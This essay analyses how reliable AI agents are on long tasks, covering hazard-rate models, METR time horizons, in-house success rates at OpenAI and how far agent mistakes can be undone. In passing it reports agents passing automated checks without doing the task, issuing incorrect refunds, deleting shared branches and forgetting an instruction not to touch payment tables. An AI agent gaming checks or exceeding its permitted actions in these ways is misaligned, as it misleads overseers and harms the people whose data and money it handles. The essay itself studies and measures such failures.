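Steps are an awkward unit for real agent work because one agent may need three hundred commands for a task that another finishes in thirty. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) instead measures a task by how long it takes a person. He uses data from METR, a research organisation that runs AI agents on computing tasks and compares the results with human working times. METR reports each agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

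Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next unit of work if it has not failed so far, is constant. An agent that reaches the sixtieth minute is then as likely to fail in that minute as it was in the first. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, so Ord described the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work would have a one-in-four chance of finishing two days' work.

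The horizon at any other success rate follows in a few lines. With a hazard rate λ, the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Setting this equal to a success rate *p* gives a horizon of −ln(*p*)/λ, and setting it equal to 0.5 gives −ln(0.5)/λ. Dividing the first by the second removes λ:

horizon at *p* = 50% horizon × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5)

Under this rule, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, could do about 13 hours of work at 80% reliability, 35 minutes at 99% and 3.5 minutes at 99.9%. From 99% upwards, each additional nine cuts the maximum task length to about a tenth. An agent with an even chance of completing a week's work may therefore need a check every half hour in a job that requires 99% reliability.

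Ord's evidence for a constant hazard was suggestive. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where a constant hazard predicts 19. People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was over 20%. Ord thought people might be better at fixing earlier mistakes. He also noted that the figures pooled people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

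### Three curves through the same data

METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic:

success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/β). With β = 0.8, the 40-hour agent has a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes.

Gus Hamilton fitted a third curve to METR's data early in 2026. He used a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. Its shape parameter *k* determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1, as in a part that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1, as in a product whose faulty units break in the first week. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

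The table gives the results for the 40-hour agent, with a Weibull shape of 0.6.

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 7 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 26 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 36% | 35% |

All three agents have the same 50% horizon, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about seventeen. Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to drop his assumption of a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he concluded that agents do better than he had thought on very long tasks and worse on short ones. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but the shape of the decline had hardly changed over the years.

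Ord also reported that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead, but the fitted Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. He called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems to be the most useful result for anyone deciding what to leave unchecked.

Extrapolating from a 50% horizon is a poor substitute for counting failures on the job itself. A company could be 95% confident that the failure rate on that job is below 1% after about 300 independent attempts without a failure.

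### Whether the hazard falls during a task

Whether the hazard rises or falls as an agent works affects supervision as well as forecasting. If it falls, a supervisor should watch the first hour closely and can relax later. If it rises, the supervisor should cut the work into short pieces and check between them.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that horizon curves cannot settle whether an agent's chance of failure falls as it works through a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Over the first hour, the average chance of failure is about 25%. By the sixth hour, the agent has failed at nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the surviving attempts are on easy ones, and the average chance of failure in that hour is under 3%. The hazard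 seems to fall by nine-tenths, even though it stays the same for each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazards rise. Better measurements of the curve would not distinguish between these explanations. Hamilton's low values of *k* are therefore compatible with hazards that fall, stay level or rise.

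Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed half the time. The agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and Zhao uses it to separate those differences from changes in the hazard.

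The test compares two runs of a one-hour task with one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding at both one-hour runs is as likely as succeeding at the two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so success at the two-hour task is less likely than success at both one-hour runs. It is more likely if the hazard falls.

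Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval indicated a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a fault such as a broken server. In the newer release, the same comparison indicated a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test this way. But the results indicated a rising hazard for none of ten models when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, leaving out those whose times it had estimated.

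These results count against Ord's revision, but they don't establish that the hazard rises. Zhao has to assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour one. But a two-hour programming problem may be harder from its first minute. Zhao says that only experiments that observe the same task at several lengths can settle whether the hazard rises.

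### Experiments that make the work longer

A few experiments come close to that. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned each of a set of common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the necessary knowledge, so the models could fail only in carrying out the plan.

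Nearly all the open models tested got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers scored each addition separately, whether or not the previous total was right, so the decline was not just an earlier mistake carried forward.

Sinha and colleagues then altered the models' records of their own earlier answers. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the first, so length alone caused some of the decline. The more errors the researchers planted in the record, the worse the next answer became, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect.

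Thinking also let models complete much longer runs. When the task put all its steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps before its success rate dropped below 50%, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Under the simple formula, those figures correspond to about one lasting error in 3,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 600 for Claude. The success rate of such a model may still fall exponentially, as LeCun argued, but the drop comes hundreds of times later than a 1% error rate per token would suggest.

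Sinha and colleagues also see reason for hope, because an accuracy gain that looks small on a short test can make much longer tasks possible. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step extends the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. If each additional nine of accuracy takes equal effort, as Karpathy thinks, each round of effort still makes the achievable task about ten times longer.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports 23,392 attempts at 396 more realistic tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The tasks take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success across ten open-weight models (models published for anyone to run) fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

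The drop depended heavily on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for finished parts, programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. In the study's pilot, agents needed only four to eight tool calls for document jobs that take a person 45 to 60 minutes, but 15 to 25 for programming jobs of the same length. The time a job takes a person is evidently only a rough guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

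Most of the figures reported by Khanal and colleagues contradict their claim that success falls faster than the compounding formula predicts. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as equivalent to four short ones. DeepSeek V3 succeeded at 92.9% of short tasks, so the formula predicts that it would succeed at 0.929^4, or about 74%, of the long ones. It succeeded at 84.8%. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models beat the prediction, and only Qwen3 30B fell well short.

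Some failures on long tasks also had causes other than errors adding up. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part of a task in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest. An agent that fails this early has met a harder task, and Zhao warns against confusing a task's difficulty with its length.

**Adding steps to a task.** Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting steps that an agent could not skip or by joining several tasks into one. Their test, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, with over 3,100 recorded runs. For both GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success held up or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on web tasks and later on database and operating-system tasks. A constant error rate per step would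 instead make success fall by the same proportion with each added step.

The researchers used a language model to sort the failures into seven types, after checking its judgements against a person's on 40 runs. About 72.5% of the failures arose during the work, from causes such as misread instructions, bad plans and mistakes carried forward. The rest came from limits of the agent's design, such as forgotten constraints; for example, an agent told at the start never to touch the payments tables could forget this later.

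*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) reports the steepest declines in success rates. Mittal ran nine models through 10,664 artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances or editing a string of letters. In the task most like agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time when the chain had two links, but with sixteen links the best model succeeded 33% of the time.

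The compounding formula fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but some of the exceptions were large. Qwen2.5-72B followed eight links successfully in 87% of attempts. From that, the formula predicts about 76% at sixteen links, but the model succeeded in only 13%. Tests of up to eight links would have given little warning of this drop.

Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last, and took this as evidence of a rising hazard. The evidence is weak because Mittal also reports that agents rarely recovered after an error. If errors persist, accuracy will fall in later steps even when the chance of a first error stays the same. The paper's projections for common benchmarks are even less reliable. Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps at 61% accuracy per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

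Nearly all these experiments used weak or dated models. Mittal's tests included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, Khanal and colleagues used only open-weight models, and Sinha and colleagues used small models with thinking turned off for their main runs. The task lengths at which the models failed are therefore out of date. The shapes of the curves may still hold for newer models, but this is uncertain because turning on thinking was enough to remove the self-conditioning.

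### Errors that lie unnoticed

A driving error usually causes harm right away or not at all. After a car corrects a drift, the next mile is no more dangerous than the last. Even when the Cruise car misread its collision, the harm followed within moments. This is why a crash rate per million miles is so useful. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a ten-mile Waymo ride has about a 1 in 150,000 chance of an injury crash, and what happened on the previous ride makes little difference.

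An agent's error can stay in the work and change everything after it. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) showed this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to process hundreds of records and number each one. At first, with no interference, the model made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its past answers so that the count was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each new record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

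The model could count correctly, but nothing in its task prompted it to question the number it had written down. Wang and colleagues give an example from office work where an agent builds a table early in an analysis without excluding deleted records. Every later calculation uses that table, so all the totals are too high, even though each later step is correct.

The harm a mistake does also depends on when someone notices it. In a 100-step task, an agent that catches a mistake immediately has to redo only one step. If the mistake comes at a random point and nobody catches it until the end, about fifty later steps, on average, may depend on it. If it is found only after delivery, it may have spread into other people's work, and rerunning the agent won't remove it from there.

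Delayed discovery can also make agents look more reliable than they are. Some crashes may go unnoticed or unreported, but most serious ones are hard to miss, so a robotaxi company can count them fairly well. A company whose agents wrote a thousand reports last month knows only about the errors someone has found, so the true failure rate may be higher than the one it measured.

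## Measuring how reliable agents are now and how fast that is changing

In November 2026, METR estimated that the best agents had about an even chance of finishing a computing task that takes a person close to a working week. The same week, OpenAI estimated that its agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research jobs its staff gave them. Both estimates can be right, because they measure different work in different ways. Someone deciding whether to stop checking an agent needs to know which estimate is based on work more like the agent's job.

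### METR's time horizons

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, for roughly a thousand runs in all, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the results, and staff look for runs in which the agent passed the check without doing the task. METR then fits its log-logistic curve to the results and reads off the 50% and 80% horizons.

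The hours measure how long a task takes a human, and the agent is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. METR's testers start each task with little context, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so an employee who already knew the code would need less time.

| Date of estimate | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
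| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | the leading models | close to 40 hours |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks to METR's collection and estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. This is roughly consistent with the table, where the horizon rises seventeenfold in fifteen months, doubling every three and a half to four months. METR (2026) found that from 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months.

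The individual horizons are much less certain than the table suggests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. It attributes the width to METR having few very long tasks and the best models succeeding at most of the others. In May METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, a problem the longer tasks were meant to reduce. In January Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too cautious.

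The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for error in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But people vary considerably in how long they take to do the same task. If METR's human times were all wrong by a similar margin, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92. The doubling time might also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

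Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models are now well past 30 minutes, so this objection applies more to the older part of METR's trend than to the past year.

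GPT-5's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published the figure. That is between a fifth and a sixth of its horizon at 50%. If the same ratio holds for the newest models, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about seven hours at 80%.

METR does not give a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If a bug made 1% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has. A rough calculation below suggests that the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly on real work at OpenAI.

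**Work that a program cannot score.** METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because it had inadequate tests, bad formatting or poor quality. Automatic scoring would have counted much of that code as a success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers.

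METR's November update included some tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now rate "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year ago rated "clearly below" it.

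METR's results are strong evidence that progress has not stalled on programming work that a computer can check. On work that requires judgment, a change of about one grade in a year is too small to show whether progress has stalled or is only delayed, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to stay hard to establish. For now, this contrast fits the forecast that agents will work alone in some jobs well before others.

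### Repeated attempts at the same task

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent has an even chance at every task or that it always solves the same half. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To separate these cases, researchers use pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. They took the measure from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* recorded runs, the estimate for that task is

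pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of those choices in which every run was a success, and researchers then average it over all the tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sets *k* equal to *n*, which leaves the share of tasks that the agent solved every time.

If every run has the same independent chance *p* of success, pass^k is *p*^*k*. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often depart from this, and GPT-5's results were far from it. With a 50% chance of success on every run of every task, GPT-5 would have passed six runs in a row on only 1.6% of tasks, but it did so on about a third. A company that could identify those tasks beforehand could leave them to the agent with some confidence.

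Small samples make pass^k easy to misread. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row are satisfied. But an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. With ten runs, the formula can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so one more success would have raised the result ninefold. The estimate is right on average over many batches of ten runs, but a single batch is nearly useless for predicting eight successes in a row.

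Developers often instead quote pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is practically 100%. Pass@k is the right measure when a program can pick out a successful attempt, as a proof checker can, but not for an agent that pays invoices.

### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It defines twelve metrics in four groups. The consistency metrics compare an agent's results, actions and costs across repeated runs. The robustness metrics measure how the agent performs when a tool breaks or someone rewords the request. The predictability metrics compare the agent's stated confidence with its results, and the safety metrics measure how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

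Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tests agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and multi-step reasoning, and on τ-bench's simulated airline desk. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and barely at all on open-ended tasks. Of all the evidence on agents, this comes closest to supporting a stall.

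Agents handle tool failures well, but rewording a request without changing its meaning can still change the outcome. They tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but carry them out in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The latest models break rules much less often, but their most common violations are incorrect charges and refunds, which is a concern for companies that want to automate refunds.

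Consistency may have stalled partly because of how the team defines it. An agent that fails the same task every time counts as consistent. If a better model starts to succeed at that task half the time, its accuracy rises but its consistency falls. This may also help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Safety and predictability scores also rose almost everywhere once the team removed tasks with grading errors, so some of the apparent unreliability came from the tests.

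The results on predictability are harder to explain away, and they matter more for supervision. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their average success rate. But an agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks would be perfectly calibrated if it gave 70% confidence for every one, and its user would not know which ones to check. Models have made little progress at discrimination, the separate skill of picking out likely failures, and on some tests they have got worse. The company that wanted to leave the dependable third of tasks to GPT-5 could not have relied on the agent to identify them.

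None of these scores can be converted into a success rate such as 99.9%. An index that combines how steady an agent's costs are with how often it issues wrong refunds can show that reliability is lagging, but a manager can't use it to predict how many tasks in a thousand will go wrong.

### Success rates in real work

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what happens when people give agents their actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers jobs that its own research staff delegated. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

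| Time the job would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, in which they monitor a model while it trains, but at only 25% of complex programming jobs on inference code, the software that runs a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The highest rate is still below one nine of reliability, or 90%.

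According to an earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI agent classifies each work session as a success or a failure, and the analysts leave out sessions where the outcome is uncertain. If a third of sessions had uncertain outcomes, a reported success rate of 46% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 64%. The true rate is probably below the reported one, because agents tend to do best on work whose results are easy to verify.

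The choice of jobs can also bias the trend. Suppose an agent never improves, and always succeeds at 70% of precisely specified jobs and 10% of vague ones. If a fifth of its jobs are precise, its success rate is 22%. If its users learn what it is good at and raise that share to three-fifths, the rate rises to 46%. These rates are almost exactly OpenAI's figures for March and October.

The bias could also go the other way, because people give a better agent harder work. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. Sorting the jobs by length removes some of the effect, but a four-hour job in October may still have been harder than a four-hour job in March. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. To measure the improvement alone, it would have to give October's agents a sample of March's jobs.

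Taken at face value, these figures are consistent with a delay. Success roughly doubled in seven months, so progress has not stalled, but an agent that fails at more than half of its afternoon-length jobs is far from ready to work unchecked. Agents failed this often even on jobs that AI researchers, who know the tools better than almost anyone, thought worth handing over.

Other companies' results are harder to compare. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure measures how much work people hand over, but it is very weak evidence of how often that work goes wrong. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects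 of an employee.

The fastest rise has been on freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

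Agents improved enough within about a year to show that the 2.5% was not a sign they had stalled. But the index doesn't support either a short or a long delay, because the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% mostly reflects projects that agents could not do before and now sometimes can. The rise is small when measured in nines of reliability. Failures fell from 97.5% of projects to 58.7%, a cut of two-fifths, while each additional nine requires a cut of nine-tenths.

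### Ramez Naam's critique of the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He compares benchmark horizons with the success rates that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the real-work horizon for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's.

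Naam also compares the in-house figures with an estimate for the best model available on 1 September. That model's estimated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. A manager who took the 26.7 hours literally would give an agent about three working days of work, but the in-house data suggest that it could succeed 80% of the time only on jobs of about 10 minutes.

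OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The log-logistic curve that METR uses can be drawn through the two rates for each month, treating the jobs as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| Estimated from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are crude because the curve always fits two points exactly, and because the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest jobs in the table of rates. Still, the 16-minute estimate is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The calculation also suggests that the length of job agents complete half the time grew more than two and a half times in seven months, while the length they complete 80% of the time grew by only about a quarter. If so, METR's expectation that horizons at all success rates grow together would fail in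 real work, at the high success rates that matter most for leaving agents unchecked. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

Naam's critics have made three replies, one of which is that the comparison uses the wrong measure. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than taking them from METR's own tests. This objection somewhat weakens the 26.7-hour figure. METR's November figure of close to 40 hours at 50% suggests an 80% horizon of about seven hours, if GPT-5's ratio between the two still holds. That is still about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so correcting the measure eliminates the 133-fold gap but not the 33-fold one.

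Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which could explain why the best benchmark results look so much better than those two companies' experience. But it can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because Naam calculated those by comparing each company's in-house results with benchmark estimates for the same models. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, which Naam considers irresponsible.

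The third reply is that some delegated jobs are impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when there is no bug, and no agent or person could succeed. If a tenth of jobs were like that, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and with a constant hazard this would roughly halve its 80% horizon. About 19.5% of jobs would have to be impossible to produce a 33-fold gap at 80%. That share is conceivable in research, but it would shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third. This is too little to explain the gap at 50%, which is about eighteenfold, with a horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks and a little over two hours in OpenAI's offices.

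Part of the remaining gap may come from how METR measures task length. METR counts the hours a capable person who is new to the code would need, while a job at OpenAI would normally go to someone who already knows it. If that insider works several times faster, a job that takes them one hour counts as several hours on METR's scale. The rest of the gap probably reflects real weakness at messy work, where requirements are unstated and no test can check the results. Naam's evidence therefore supports a long delay for work of that kind, and the nearly flat 80% horizon, if real, would be an early sign of a stall.

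### How long each nine takes

If an agent's hazard rate stays constant during a task, METR's doubling times give an estimate of how long each of Karpathy's nines would take. Adding a nine means cutting the hazard rate to about a tenth, which makes the horizon ten times as long and so takes about 3.32 doublings. That is about 23 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

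If the hazard is not constant, the other two curves fitted to METR's data give longer times. The table compares all three for an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50%:

| | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a one-hour task now | 98.3% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Time per nine, doubling every 3.6 months | 12 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| Time per nine, doubling every 7 months | 23 months | 29 months | 39 months |
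| Time until 99.9% on a one-hour task, doubling every 3.6 months | 15 months | 26 months | 37 months |

Even if the recent pace continues, the best agents will need one to three more years to reach 99.9% reliability on one-hour tasks of the kind METR uses. At the older pace, they would need two and a half to six years. Both estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape as it moves to longer tasks, which nobody has tested at 99.9%.

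It is also uncertain whether the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold in METR's earlier estimate, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been shifting computing power to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and that this shift would bring smaller gains once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their spending. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November shows no slowdown so far.

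OpenAI's real-work figures imply slower improvement than METR's tasks do. Under the constant-hazard model, the hazard for OpenAI's agents (their chance of failing per unit of job length) fell by nearly half between March and October for both lengths of job. At that rate, cutting the hazard tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, would take about two years. But the model fits these figures badly. In October, the agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter jobs, so the model would predict 21% on jobs twice as long, but they achieved 35%.

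The driving record offers several rates to set beside these:

- Karpathy's estimate of two or three nines in his five years at Tesla comes to between 20 and 30 months each.
- Waymo's reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles show a test driver taking over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and once every 30,000 in 2020. That is a tenfold improvement every three and a half years or so.
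- Going from the 1995 minivan's manual miles to Waymo's present injury crashes is about 4.4 nines in 31 years, or seven years each. The true pace was slower, because part of the gain is only the change of measure.

None of these measurements is clean. Waymo, for instance, chose which takeovers to report and changed where it tested from year to year. Still, every driving rate is slower than the 12 months per nine that METR's recent trend implies. The two years per nine suggested by OpenAI's jobs are within Karpathy's range, so the driving record may be a fair guide to how fast agents improve at messy office work but underestimate how fast they improve at programming that a computer can check.

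We can't tell from these dates whether each nine takes equal *effort*, because AI companies have spent more every year. A steady doubling time would therefore mean that each nine cost more than the last, and the recent acceleration may only reflect faster spending.

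## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

The best reply to the driving comparison is that many agents do not need to be as reliable as a driver, because their mistakes, unlike crashes, can be undone. A programmer can reverse a bad edit in under a minute, so an agent that gets one edit in ten wrong may be no more than a nuisance.

An action is reversible if someone can easily and fully undo its effects once they notice the error. In the discount-code repair, changing the function is reversible, but emailing 5,000 customers to tell them they paid too little is not. The reply holds only to the extent that the undo works, and each kind of undo has limits.

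### What each kind of undo can recover

Programmers keep code under version control, usually with a program called Git, which stores a snapshot of the project each time someone commits (saves) a set of changes. An agent normally works on a branch, a separate line of snapshots, and its changes reach the main code only when someone merges them. If the changes are wrong, a programmer can restore the earlier version with a command or two.

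Git can restore only what somebody committed. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command to reverse a bad edit and also lost their uncommitted work. Agents can damage committed work as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server. If an agent publishes a password along with the code, reverting the change does not remove the password from copies people have already made.

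A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. To move stock between warehouses, a program subtracts from one row, adds to another, and then commits both changes. Until it commits, it can roll back and leave the database as it was. After that, undoing a mistake requires a backup. Engineers load the last full copy and, if they kept a log of later changes, replay it up to the moment before the mistake.

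These recipes work when someone has followed them. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran 22 scripted mistakes on four database systems. With the minimum backup each vendor recommends, they recovered every protected row. But on two of the systems, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created was still there after the restoration.

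Backups also expire. The hosting company Railway keeps scheduled daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to Railway's *Backups*. If an agent corrupts a shop's prices and nobody notices for two weeks, the daily backups from before the error are gone, and restoring a weekly one would lose at least two weeks of orders. After three months, no uncorrupted backup is left.

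In a staged release, a company gives new software to perhaps 1% of its users, compares their error rate with everyone else's, and widens the release if nothing looks wrong. If errors rise, it switches those users back to the old version. Switching back does not undo any harm already done, such as a double charge, and a fault that goes undetected reaches every user.

A dry run prints what a command would do without doing it, for example by listing the 300 files it would delete. Like automatic checks, it can prevent damage but not repair it. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a check that catches 95.8% of invalid shell commands before they run, while wrongly rejecting 10% of valid ones. But a valid command can still delete the wrong folder. Some bad edits also produce no error message. When Althoubi shifted files by one line, edits that located their target by line number corrupted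 99.1% of the files.

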